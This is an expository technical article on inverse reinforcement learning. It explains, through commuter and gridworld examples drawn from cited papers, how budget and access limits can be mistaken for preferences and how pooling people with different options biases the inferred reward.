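# Learning shared values from people who had different options

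## How a reward is inferred from several people's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of what someone does to infer what they are trying to obtain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, which is a number for each act in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. The people whose behaviour is recorded are called demonstrators, and the person or program that infers the reward is called the learner.

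Researchers were asking how to infer a reward from behaviour before the problem was called inverse reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether a controller's cost function could be recovered from its decisions. Economists took up similar problems about human preferences in the 1970s. The largest published application so far, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

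Copying what people do is of little use once circumstances change. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of what drivers would do under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated Danes' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated what people with those preferences would do under other rates.

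### The commuter's problem

For example, people may travel to work each morning by bus or by car, but some have no car. In England in 2025, 25 per cent of households had none, according to *NTS 2025* (2026), the official National Travel Survey.

The standard model of such a person is a Markov decision process. The *state* $s$ is everything this morning that affects the choice, such as whether there is a car outside and how much money is in the bank. The *action* $a$ is what the commuter does, such as take the bus, drive, or buy a car. *Transition probabilities* $p(s'\mid s,a)$ give the chance of each possible state tomorrow, given today's state and action. For example, buying a car makes it very likely that tomorrow starts with a car outside. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is what the commuter gets from taking that action in that state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets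 how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward tomorrow counts nine tenths as much as the same reward today. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability that the commuter takes each action in each state.

The feasible set $A_i(s)$ contains the actions that person $i$ can take in state $s$. For someone without a car, it does not include driving.

### From rewards to probabilities

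The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads:

$$Q_i(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_i(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')$$

Here $V_i(s')$ is the worth to person $i$ of being in state $s'$ and carrying on from there. Most of the work in this field then supposes that people choose by the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

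$$\pi_i(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_i(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'\in A_i(s)} \exp\big(Q_i(s,a')/\lambda\big)}$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how random the person's choices are. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the person almost always takes the best option. For any $\lambda$ above zero, the person has some chance of taking any feasible action.

The sum in the denominator runs over the feasible set, so people with the same tastes can choose differently because they have different options. Suppose every commuter values a car trip at 1 and a bus trip at 0, $\lambda$ is 1, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow. A car owner then drives on $e/(e+1)$, or 73 per cent, of mornings. A commuter without a car takes the bus every morning. She would drive as often as the owner if she had a car, so a learner that wrongly assumes she has one will underestimate the value of a car trip.

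Suppose everyone also has a bicycle, worth −1. The car owner drives on 67 per cent of mornings, takes the bus on 24 and cycles on 9. The commuter without a car takes the bus on 73 per cent and cycles on 27. Both take the bus about 2.7 times as often as they cycle. Econometricians call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, define it as the rule that one person's relative choice probabilities stay the same when the set of options changes. The rule would make limits on people's options easy to handle, but it holds only if removing an option leaves the values of the others unchanged. When a choice affects later ones, a missing option also lowers the value of later states. Cycling to save the bus fare is worth more to someone who can put the money towards a car than to someone who could never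 drive one, so their bus-to-bicycle ratios can differ even though their rewards are the same.

Econometricians derived the same formula, the softmax, from different assumptions. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, which John Rust developed in 1987 from Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices, the commuter takes the best option every morning. She looks erratic only because the analyst cannot see influences such as the rain, a late alarm or a colleague with a spare seat. If these unseen influences follow an extreme value distribution, her choice probabilities follow the softmax. IRL researchers usually derive it by adding a bonus to the reward for varied behaviour, measured by its entropy. Rawat and Rust show that the two approaches lead to the same values and probabilities, though they see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of her own choices. For commuters,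 the econometric explanation seems more natural.

The rule also applies to much more than demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons, corrections and even switching a robot off as choices of this kind. Interpreting any of them this way requires a set of alternatives that the person could have chosen instead.

### What one person's behaviour leaves open

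Even if the learner has observed one commuter long enough to determine her policy exactly, and also has the transition probabilities, $\gamma$, and $\lambda$, it cannot recover her reward.

One trivial ambiguity is that adding 5 to the reward of every action in every state leaves a person's behaviour unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences in value. Behaviour can therefore identify a reward at best up to a constant shift.

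The more serious ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Pick any number $h(s)$ for each state and replace the reward by

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Adding $\gamma h(\text{next state}) - h(\text{current state})$ to the reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $h$ is any function of the state, does not change behaviour. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain this as raising the reward in one period and lowering it in the next. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $h$ is 10 in any state with a car and 0 in any state without one, and a commuter who buys a car keeps it. The reward for buying the car rises by $0.9\times10-0=9$, and the reward for each later day with the car falls by $10-0.9\times10=1$. Discounted back to the day of purchase, those losses add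 up to $0.9+0.81+0.729+\dots=9$, which cancels the gain. So a commuter who enjoys buying a car more than driving it behaves the same as one who buys a car in order to drive it.

Cao and colleagues prove how far this goes. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any list of numbers $v(s)$ for the worth of the states. Exactly one reward produces both:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

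Behaviour alone gives no information about $v$, so one number per state remains undetermined. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. A state with only one feasible action supplies none, so the commuter who has only the bus gives the learner no information about her tastes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward is also undetermined wherever the demonstrator never goes.

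This does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose, however, that cars begin to fail for good after one day's use. The car-buyer's reward from the example still adds 9 for the purchase but now subtracts only 0.9 afterwards. A learner that had inferred this reward would still predict that the commuter is keen to buy, even though she wanted the car for driving and has lost most of her reason to buy one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learned reward can carry over to new transition laws and new limits only if the learner has recovered it up to a constant. This requirement is a problem here because researchers often study people with few options to find out what they would do with more. Demonstrators who face different environments can sometimes supply the missing information.

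### Budget, access and ability

A commuter who never drives may be short of money, may live in a household where someone else takes the car, or may be unable to drive. These are limits of budget, access and ability, and figures for England suggest that no one of them can stand in for the others. In 2025, some 44 per cent of households in the lowest fifth of incomes had no car, which looks like a matter of budget. But 17 per cent of households in the highest fifth had no car either, and money is an unlikely explanation for most of them. According to the factsheet of *NTS 2025*, only 74 per cent of residents aged 17 and over held a driving licence, so about a quarter could not legally drive even if every adult were given a car.

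Each kind of limit can enter the model in more than one place. A budget can be part of the state: the bank balance is a number that spending lowers, and when it is low the feasible set shrinks. It can also enter as a cap on long-run cost, in what is known as a constrained Markov decision process. If $c(s,a)$ is what an action costs, the person maximises reward subject to

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b$$

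The left side is a discounted average of daily spending. Suppose driving costs £10 a day, the bus costs £4, and the cap is £6. The commuter can drive on any given morning, but on no more than a third of mornings overall. Without the cap, her tastes would lead her to drive on 73 per cent. Because the cap limits only the average, she can still have an expensive week, which she could not if her bank balance had run out. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) relates such caps to outright bans. A budget above zero sets a soft limit, while a budget of zero rules out every action that costs anything.

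A lack of access most often appears in the model as a missing action. It can also change the transitions, as when a bus exists but comes so rarely that choosing it usually means arriving late. Ability works in the same two ways. Someone who cannot drive lacks the action, and a nervous new driver has it but with a worse spread of outcomes. Given those outcomes, the nervous driver is not making a mistake when she takes the bus. Methods such as the one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) address a different case, in which people choose badly among things they could do well. That method learns from several imperfect people without assuming that any of them is optimal.

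Differences in wealth need not be a problem for the learner. If the data record each commuter's budget and the learner includes it in the state, rich and poor commuters can be treated as the same decision-maker observed in different states. The softmax sum for each person then covers only the options that person could afford. The learner compares car and bus using only people who had both options, so it doesn't mistake being unable to afford a car for preferring the bus. This requires that the learner knows which options each budget allows, and that people with the same budget and options share a reward. If the data don't record wealth, the learner can't make this correction.

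Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves on its own, whatever people do, then even a complete record of any number of demonstrators cannot determine the reward up to a single constant. Wealth is an example if nobody's choices affect it. The learner could add 5 to every reward of the rich and nothing to those of the poor without changing any of its predictions about behaviour. It can therefore learn how each group ranks the bus against the car, but not which group is better off.

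### Options that nobody noticed

A person can also fail to choose something because she never saw it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she compared both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. They point out that the softmax sum in the robot's calculation runs over the set of options the robot assumes she had, which may differ from the set she actually chose from.

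A shopper who overlooks the cheap peanuts on the lower shelf could still have bought them, whereas a commuter without a car could not have driven. Econometricians often treat the two problems together. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), for example, groups unrecorded options with limited attention, since in either case a choice may reflect only the options on the person's list. That is reasonable for fitting a model, but the remedies differ, because the shopper needs someone to point out the lower shelf and the commuter needs a car. The usual practice handles neither problem. According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), researchers most commonly assume, often without saying so, that everyone chose from the whole feasible range or from some known part of it.

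### Four cases

With several demonstrators, the rewards may be shared or different, and so may the limits.

- **Same rewards, same limits.** Everyone faces one decision process, and pooling their records just gives more data. Constant shifts and potential shaping remain.
- **Same rewards, different limits.** This is the commuter example, and also the setting of Rolland and colleagues, whose demonstrators pursue one reward in different environments. It rests on a shared-taste assumption: people differ only in what they can do.
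- **Different rewards, same limits.** *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) takes drivers as its example. Some are aggressive and some cautious, but all face the same speed limits and lane boundaries. The method sorts them into groups and looks for the limits they have in common.
- **Different rewards, different limits.** Here tastes and options may also go together. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) allows for exactly this kind of correlation.

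The last case can mislead even a learner who knows what each person had to choose from. Tomlinson and colleagues imagine a town of pet buyers, a quarter of them cat people and the rest dog people. Cat people choose a dog a quarter of the time and dog people three quarters of the time, whether or not fish are also on offer. But shops show fish to three quarters of dog people and only a quarter of cat people. In the pooled records, buyers choose a dog half the time when the choice is cat or dog, and 70 per cent of the time when there are fish as well. The fish therefore seem to make dogs more attractive, although the true average across the whole town is 62.5 per cent with or without them.

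They also prove that this cannot happen if either the tastes or the options are unrelated to who is choosing. The pooled frequencies for each set of options then equal the population's average. This is reassuring about the two middle cases, but only where someone has recorded the options. Without that record, the learner cannot tell from a commuter's daily bus rides whether she owns a car but dislikes driving, or would like to drive but has no car.

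## How one person's binding limit comes to look like a taste

A learner can mistake a limit for a taste even when it observes only one person. The commuter whose spending is capped at an average of £6 a day drives on a third of mornings, though without the cap she would drive on 73 per cent. A learner without information about the cap observes only that she takes the bus twice as often as the car. Using the softmax rule, it infers that she values the bus more than the car by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when in fact she values the car more by 1.

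Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out how a binding limit comes to look like a taste when a demonstrator faces caps on long-run cost. The central quantity is the *shadow price* of a cap, which is how much more value the demonstrator can attain per unit of loosening in the cap.

### The capped decision problem

Subject to the cap $b$ on her discounted average of the costs $c(s,a)$, the person maximises

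$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\Omega(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\Omega$ is a *regulariser*, a penalty that depends on how the person spreads her choices in a state. If $\Omega$ is $-\lambda$ times the entropy, a person without a cap follows the softmax rule. The theory also covers other regularisers, but most of it requires $\Omega$ to be strictly convex, meaning that a blend of two different ways of choosing always has a lower penalty than the average of their penalties. Strict convexity ensures that there is exactly one best policy.

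This problem is awkward to solve directly because what the commuter does today affects which states she will be in later. Researchers therefore describe her behaviour by its *occupancy measure* $\mu(s,a)$, the share of her discounted time that she spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. If $\mu$ is 0.2 for "car outside, take the bus", then she leaves the car at home and takes the bus on a fifth of her days, with earlier days counting for more.

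Her average reward is now the sum of $\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and her average cost is the sum of $\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. The shares cannot be negative, and the time she spends in each state must match how often she starts or arrives there. These requirements are all linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat sides, which the paper calls $\mathcal{M}$. A cap on average cost is also linear, so it cuts off part of the solid along a flat plane. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a strictly convex $\Omega$ gives a strictly convex penalty $f(\mu)$ on the occupancy measure, so the problem is to find the single highest point of a smooth hill above a flat-sided region.

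### From a cap to a price

Their Proposition 3.4 turns the cap into a price. Suppose that, instead of obeying the cap, the commuter pays a charge of $\xi$ for each unit she spends above it and receives a refund at the same rate for each unit she leaves unspent. She then maximises

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)-f(\mu)+\xi\Big(b-\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\Big)$$

If the charge is too low, she overspends, and if it is too high, she leaves money unspent that she would have liked to use. As long as some behaviour keeps her spending strictly below the cap, there is a charge $\xi^*$ at which her best result when paying the charge equals her best result under the cap. This charge is the shadow price, and her capped behaviour is one of the best responses to it.

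The term $\xi^* b$ is the same whatever she does, so it doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Dropping it leaves the problem of a person with no cap and a reward of $r-\xi^*c$. By strict convexity, this problem has only one best answer, which must be the capped behaviour. A capped person with reward $r$ therefore behaves exactly like an uncapped person whose reward is $r$ minus the shadow price $\xi^*$ times the cost $c$.

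For the commuter, driving costs £10 and the bus £4, so the gap between their modified rewards is $1-6\xi^*$. The gap estimated from her choices is $-0.69$, which makes the shadow price 0.28 per pound. The learner has subtracted 2.82 from the reward for each car trip and 1.13 from the reward for each bus trip, and has recorded these amounts as dislikes. More data cannot correct this, because a person who really had those dislikes would make the same choices.

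Without a regulariser, the last step fails. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which a person has two actions, worth 0 and 1, and may take the better one at most three quarters of the time. She takes it exactly that often. The shadow price is 1, so both modified rewards are 0 and every policy is optimal under them, including those that break the cap. A learner that used this model and ignored the cap would infer that she had no preference between the actions.

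### Which rewards fit capped behaviour

Without a cap, softmax behaviour fixes the reward up to potential shaping. Theorem 4.5 describes what a cap adds. For the softmax, the rewards that fit a policy $\pi$ are

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+\text{shaping}+\sum_{i}\xi_i\,c_i(s,a),\qquad \xi_i\ge 0$$

where the sum runs over the caps that the person uses up completely. Each $\xi_i$ can be any number from zero upwards, so the extra rewards form a cone that points in the directions of the costs. For the commuter, any gap between car and bus of $-0.69$ or more fits. She may like driving a little less than the bus, or love it beyond measure, and in either case she would drive on a third of mornings. Her behaviour gives a lower bound on her taste for driving, and a learner that ignores the cap reports the bottom of the range as if it were the answer.

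A slack cap has no such effect. Without a cap, the commuter would spend £8.39 a day on average, so a cap of £9 changes nothing. If she liked driving more than her behaviour suggests, she would have driven more, since she had money to spare. Her spending is therefore evidence about her taste, and the learner can ignore the cap. A cap of exactly £8.39 also changes nothing, and its true shadow price is zero, but the learner cannot know that, because a keener driver would have spent the same amount under that cap.

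With other regularisers, a person's behaviour can instead fail to set a lower bound on an action's reward. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 2, there is no cap, and the penalty is half the sum of the squared probabilities. The person then never takes the first action, and she would behave the same way if its reward were any amount lower. This cannot happen under the softmax, because she gives every action some probability.

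### Two actions and one cap

The paper's Example 4.4 shows the size of the error. A person in a single state chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and $\lambda$ is 1. Without a cap, she takes the second action with probability $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.88. The cap limits that probability to 0.75, so it binds, and she takes the first action with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.75.

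A learner that ignores the cap infers a gap in reward of $\ln(0.75/0.25)=\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The true gap is 2. The difference of 0.90 is the shadow price, which the learner has absorbed into the reward. If the cap then disappears, the learner predicts that she will keep taking the second action 75 per cent of the time, but she takes it 88 per cent of the time.

The estimate of 1.10 depends only on the cap. If the true gap were 5, she would still take the second action 75 per cent of the time, the learner would still infer 1.10, and the shadow price would be 3.90. Without the cap, she would take that action more than 99 per cent of the time. The error is therefore largest for the people the cap restricts most, whose behaviour will also change most when it is removed.

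A learner that accounts for the cap avoids the false answer, but it can infer only that the gap is at least 1.10, not its exact size.

### What transfer to new limits requires

Theorem 4.12 shows that, for regularisers like the softmax, a learned reward carries over to all nearby transition laws and all levels of the caps if and only if the learner has recovered the reward up to a constant. The proof first loosens the caps until none binds, which removes the cone of wrong rewards that binding caps would allow. It then finds two transition laws, as close to the original as one likes, under which constant shifts are the only form of potential shaping that leaves behaviour the same in both.

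The condition always fails if the learner puts no restriction on the reward and there is more than one state. In that case, even a very long record of one person's behaviour in one setting is not enough to determine what she would do across all these changes.

This standard is demanding because it covers changes in the transitions as well as in the caps. When only the caps change, potential shaping is harmless because it adds the same total to every policy, so it cannot change which one is best under any cap. The learner then needs to eliminate only the cone. A particular change in the transitions may also require less than the theorem does. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no condition with a graded one, based on the angles between the sets of rewards that different transition laws leave open. In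 *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain that a reward learned in one environment transfers to others whose identifiable part overlaps enough with that of the original. Both papers deal with demonstrators who have no caps, so they help with the shaping but not with the cone.

Proposition 4.14 offers a way out for a learner that can assume something about the form of the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time or comfort, and only the weights are unknown. Put the features in the columns of a matrix $\Phi$, and put the shaping directions and the costs in the columns of a matrix $\Xi$. The learner recovers the reward exactly if

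$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\Xi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\Xi$$

This means that no nonzero combination of features can equal a combination of shaping and costs. In Example 4.4, no set of features meets this condition, because a constant shift and the cost together already produce every possible pair of rewards.

A third option can help the learner distinguish a shortage of money from a tolerance for long journeys. Suppose the commuter can also cycle for free, and cares only about travel time. The bicycle takes 60 minutes, the bus 40 and the car 10. Compared with cycling, the bus saves 20 minutes for £4 and the car saves 50 minutes for £10, so both save five minutes per pound. If she cycles a lot, she may be short of money or may not mind long journeys, and the learner cannot tell which from her choices. Now suppose that traffic slows the car to 20 minutes. Taking the car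 instead of the bus then saves 20 minutes for an extra £6, which is less than five minutes per pound. A shortage of money and a tolerance for long journeys now affect her choices among the three differently, so the learner can work out both.

The condition is easy to check if the learner knows the transition law and what each action costs. The check also relies on the assumed features being right. If the commuter cares about rain as well as time, a learner that assumes only time matters may find an exact answer that is wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest that learning from several people with different transition laws and limits could reduce the need for this knowledge.

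### A test in a gridworld

To test the theory, they used a *gridworld*, a simulated board of 36 squares on which an agent moves from square to square. Each move went where the agent intended 90 per cent of the time and to a random neighbouring square otherwise. Two squares gave a reward of 0.5 and the rest gave none. The agent could spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas.

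The researchers compared a learner that knew the caps with one that ignored them. They ran each learner twice, once allowing rewards only on the 20 squares at the edge of the board and once allowing them on all 36. Only the edge version meets the rank condition. Every learner received the agent's exact occupancy measure, so none of the errors comes from a shortage of data.

| Learner | Squares that may carry reward | Error in behaviour, caps in place | Error in behaviour, caps removed | Value lost, caps removed |
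|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the caps | 20 at the edge | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Knows the caps | all 36 | 0.000002 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the caps | 20 at the edge | 0.095 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the caps | all 36 | 0.009 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The error in behaviour is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted shares of time. An error of 0.28 means the agent is in the wrong place, or makes the wrong move, 14 per cent of the time. The value lost includes the entropy bonus.

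Of the two learners that ignored the caps, the one with all 36 squares available could assign penalties to the areas the agent was avoiding. It predicted behaviour ten times as accurately as the edge-only version while the caps were in place, but lost twice as much value once the caps were removed. Anyone choosing between the two rewards by how well they fit the demonstrations would therefore have picked the one that performed worse without the caps.

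In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the exact occupancy measure with between 10 and 10,000 recorded runs and limited the size of the rewards. With more runs, the learner that was given the caps produced a policy closer to the demonstrator's. The learner that did not account for them still had a large error. The researchers think this is probably because no reward within the limits could reproduce the effect of the caps.

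### When the modified reward is good enough

One could argue that this matters little, because the modified reward reproduces what the person does, and a single reward is simpler to learn than a reward and a set of limits.

The modified reward predicts behaviour correctly as long as the transitions, the tastes and the cap stay the same, and the learner allows rewards flexible enough to contain the penalty. It also works when a single cap tightens, if the learner knows the new cap and applies it. In Example 4.4, a cap of 0.5 holds the person to 0.5 under both the true reward and the modified one. A cap's shadow price never falls as the cap tightens, so the modified reward already includes part of the new price, and the new cap supplies the rest. When the cap loosens, the modified reward can be wrong. At a cap of 0.8, the person moves to 0.8, but the modified reward predicts that she stays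 at 0.75.

The best evidence for the simple approach comes from Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier methods for inferring limits searched for a cost, a shadow price and a policy in three nested loops. If the learner can multiply its cost function by any positive number, it doesn't need to search for the price separately, because the price can be folded into the cost. They prove that ordinary IRL then solves the same problem. On five simulated robots, most of which had to keep out of part of their track, their improved version of IRL earned significantly more reward before breaking a limit than a standard three-loop method. They warn that the two programs also differed in other ways and that results varied a good deal between runs.

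But Hugessen and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the true reward and lacks only the limits. The learner can then subtract that reward, and the remainder must be the shadow price times the cost. Nobody knows the commuter's true reward, so this subtraction isn't possible for the commuter. Even in their setting, the learner has to rescale the cost for each new task, because the shadow price changes with the task.

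Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what goes wrong without that rescaling. An agent chooses a permitted path worth 1 over a path worth 2 that crosses a forbidden square. A learner can explain this choice by a penalty on the forbidden square of slightly more than 1, say 1.1. In a new environment, the forbidden path is worth 2.1 and the permitted path 0.9. The penalty lowers the forbidden path's value only to 1.0, so the learner sends the agent across the square, which it would not have done if it had inferred a ban.

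They found the same in four gridworlds when they raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and made movement less reliable. The penalties had been quicker to learn, but in the new environments they led to policies that entered forbidden squares, while the separately learned costs kept the agent out. Learning separate costs takes more data, and their upper bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

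Predictions about the commuter can go wrong in the same way even if her budget doesn't change. Suppose the bus becomes so crowded that a trip on it is worth 2 less to her. She still drives on a third of mornings, because that is all she can afford. Under the modified reward, which now favours the car by 1.31, she would drive on 79 per cent of mornings and spend an average of £8.72 a day. The learner treated her budget limit as a dislike of driving, so it now predicts more spending than she can afford.

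A ban is easier to transfer to a new environment than a soft cap. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned ban keeps the agent out of any forbidden region that the old and new environments share. They have no such guarantee for a soft cap like the commuter's. Such a cap still allows any single action, and a change in the transitions can offset the learned cost. A separate cost still transfers better than a penalty inside the reward, because changes in the reward don't alter it.

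## What averaging constrained and unconstrained people does to the learned reward

When a learner pools several people's records, a limit that constrains some of them distorts the reward it infers for all of them. The usual pooled estimate fits one reward to all the records at once and uses the same assumed set of options for every demonstrator.

### Worked derivation: bus or car

Suppose every commuter values the bus at 0 and the car at 2, $\lambda$ is 1, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow. A car owner drives on $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or 88 per cent, of mornings. A commuter without a car never drives. If half the commuters have no car and everyone contributes the same number of mornings, the pooled records show driving on 44 per cent of mornings. A learner whose model gives everyone a car then estimates the value of driving relative to the bus as $\ln(0.44/0.56)$, or about $-0.24$, so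 it ranks the bus slightly above the car even though every commuter prefers the car.

More generally, let $\alpha$ be the share of commuters who have a car and $v$ the true value of driving. The pooled share of car trips is $\alpha e^v/(1+e^v)$, and the learner infers

$$\hat v=\ln\frac{\alpha e^{v}}{1+(1-\alpha)e^{v}}$$

The estimate's sign reverses when the pooled share of car trips falls below one half, which happens when the share of people without a car exceeds $(1-e^{-v})/2$. This threshold is 43 per cent for $v=2$ and 32 per cent for a weaker preference of $v=1$. However strongly owners prefer driving, the pooled share can't exceed $\alpha$, the share of commuters with a car, so the estimate can't exceed $\ln(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. If a quarter of commuters lack a car, that limit is 1.10.

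The error can also make groups with the same tastes appear to differ. If each English household had one commuter and every commuter valued driving at 2, fitting each income group separately would give estimates of $-0.03$ for the poorest fifth, where 44 per cent of households have no car, and 1.00 for the richest fifth, where 17 per cent have none, so richer people would wrongly appear to like driving more.

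A council might use the pooled reward to estimate demand for a car-sharing scheme. When half the commuters lack a car, the council would expect new members to drive on 44 per cent of mornings, half the true figure.

### Worked derivation: several options

With more options, some of the pooled estimate is correct. Let $u_a$ be the value of option $a$, and let $W(A)=\sum_{b\in A}e^{u_b/\lambda}$ be the softmax sum over a feasible set $A$. Person $i$ chooses $a$ with probability $e^{u_a/\lambda}/W(A_i)$ if $a$ is in her feasible set $A_i$, and never otherwise. A learner that assumes everyone has every option, and can give each option its own value, will match the pooled shares exactly. The gap it infers between options $a$ and $b$ is

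$$\hat u_a-\hat u_b=u_a-u_b+\lambda\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{a\in A_i\}/W(A_i)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{b\in A_i\}/W(A_i)\big]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over people and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. If everyone has both options, the two averages are equal and the learner infers the right gap. If everyone has $b$ but only some people have $a$, the top average leaves people out, so the logarithm is negative and the learner undervalues $a$. If some people lack $a$ and others lack $b$, the error can go either way.

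If we bring back the bicycle, which is worth $-1$ and which everyone owns, car owners drive on 84 per cent of mornings, take the bus on 11 and cycle on 4, while the others still split 73 to 27 between bus and bicycle. In the pooled records, the bus is still 2.7 times as common as the bicycle, so the learner correctly infers a gap of 1 between them. But it now values the car at almost exactly 0, the same as the bus, whereas it inferred $-0.24$ without the bicycle. No single softmax reward describes the pooled choices both with and without the bicycle, even though the softmax describes each commuter's choices in both cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly points out that when people have different tastes, a type of model that can explain every individual's choices may be unable to explain the population's.

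Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, give the error for a single person. Let $\pi$ be the probability that she would pick something from her feasible set if she had every option the learner assumes she has. To describe her correctly, the learner must add $-\ln\pi$ to the value of whatever she chose. For the commuter with only a bus, $\pi$ is 12 per cent, because if she had a car she would take it on the other 88 per cent of mornings. The more she would like the options she lacks, the larger the correction.

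Under the softmax, assuming that people had fewer options than they did does no such harm. Crawford and colleagues credit this result to Daniel McFadden's 1978 work. A learner that drops every car trip and compares only the bus with the bicycle still learns the correct difference in reward between those two, but nothing about the car.

### When the learner fits shared features

Most learners estimate weights on features such as travel time and use the same weights for every option, rather than giving each option its own value. An error in the car's estimated value can therefore also distort the estimated values of options that everyone has.

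For example, suppose a trip takes 60 minutes by bicycle, 40 by bus and 10 by car, and commuters' reward depends only on time, at $-0.05$ per minute. The bus is then worth 1 more than the bicycle. Car owners average 18 minutes a trip and the others 45, so if half have a car, the pooled average is 32. The learner assumes everyone has all three options and adjusts its weight on time until its predicted average is also 32 minutes. The learned weight is $-0.011$ per minute, less than a quarter of the true weight. This makes the bus worth only 0.23 more than the bicycle, even though everyone could choose either one.

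If more than about 68 per cent of commuters have no car, the pooled average journey time exceeds 36.7 minutes, the average if people chose among the car, bus and bicycle at random. The learner then infers that people enjoy long journeys and ranks the bicycle above the bus, although everyone in the data prefers the bus.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a theorem about the same kind of reversal among people whose tastes differ. When a learner must score all options with one set of feature weights, the learned reward can rank one option above another even though everybody prefers the second. The theorem covers the standard softmax fit and many others. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so the comparisons that affect the fit most can override a unanimous one. The reversal can't happen if each option has its own score.

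Crawford and colleagues measured the effect in simulations of 1,000 people, who each chose ten times from up to five options. The true weight on one shared feature was 2. Some people lacked one randomly selected option, but the learner assumed that everyone had all five. They ran each case 20 times.

| People with four options instead of five | Estimated weight (true value 2) | Standard deviation between runs | Spread of tastes inferred by a model that lets tastes vary (true value 0) |
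|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.005 | 0.032 | 0.07 |
| 10 per cent | 1.777 | 0.021 | 0.50 |
| 30 per cent | 1.475 | 0.013 | 0.53 |
| 50 per cent | 1.281 | 0.007 | 0.45 |

More severe limits made the error larger. When 30 per cent of people had only two of the five options, the estimated weight fell to 0.86. When only 10 per cent were limited but each had lost a favourite far better than the next best option, it fell to 1.26. The last column of the table shows the results of an obvious remedy, a model that lets tastes vary from person to person. This model came closer to the right average weight, but it also inferred differences in taste among people who had none.

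Transport researchers have long known of this problem. *Captivity and Choice in Travel-Behavior Models* (1980) calls travellers who have no choice "captives", and shows that including them biases a model's weights and predictions in ways that nobody can remove afterwards. It recommends fitting models only to people who have a choice. This works in the bus-or-car example, where the owners' records alone give the correct value of 2. But the method requires knowing who the owners are, and applying the result to everyone else requires the shared-taste assumption.

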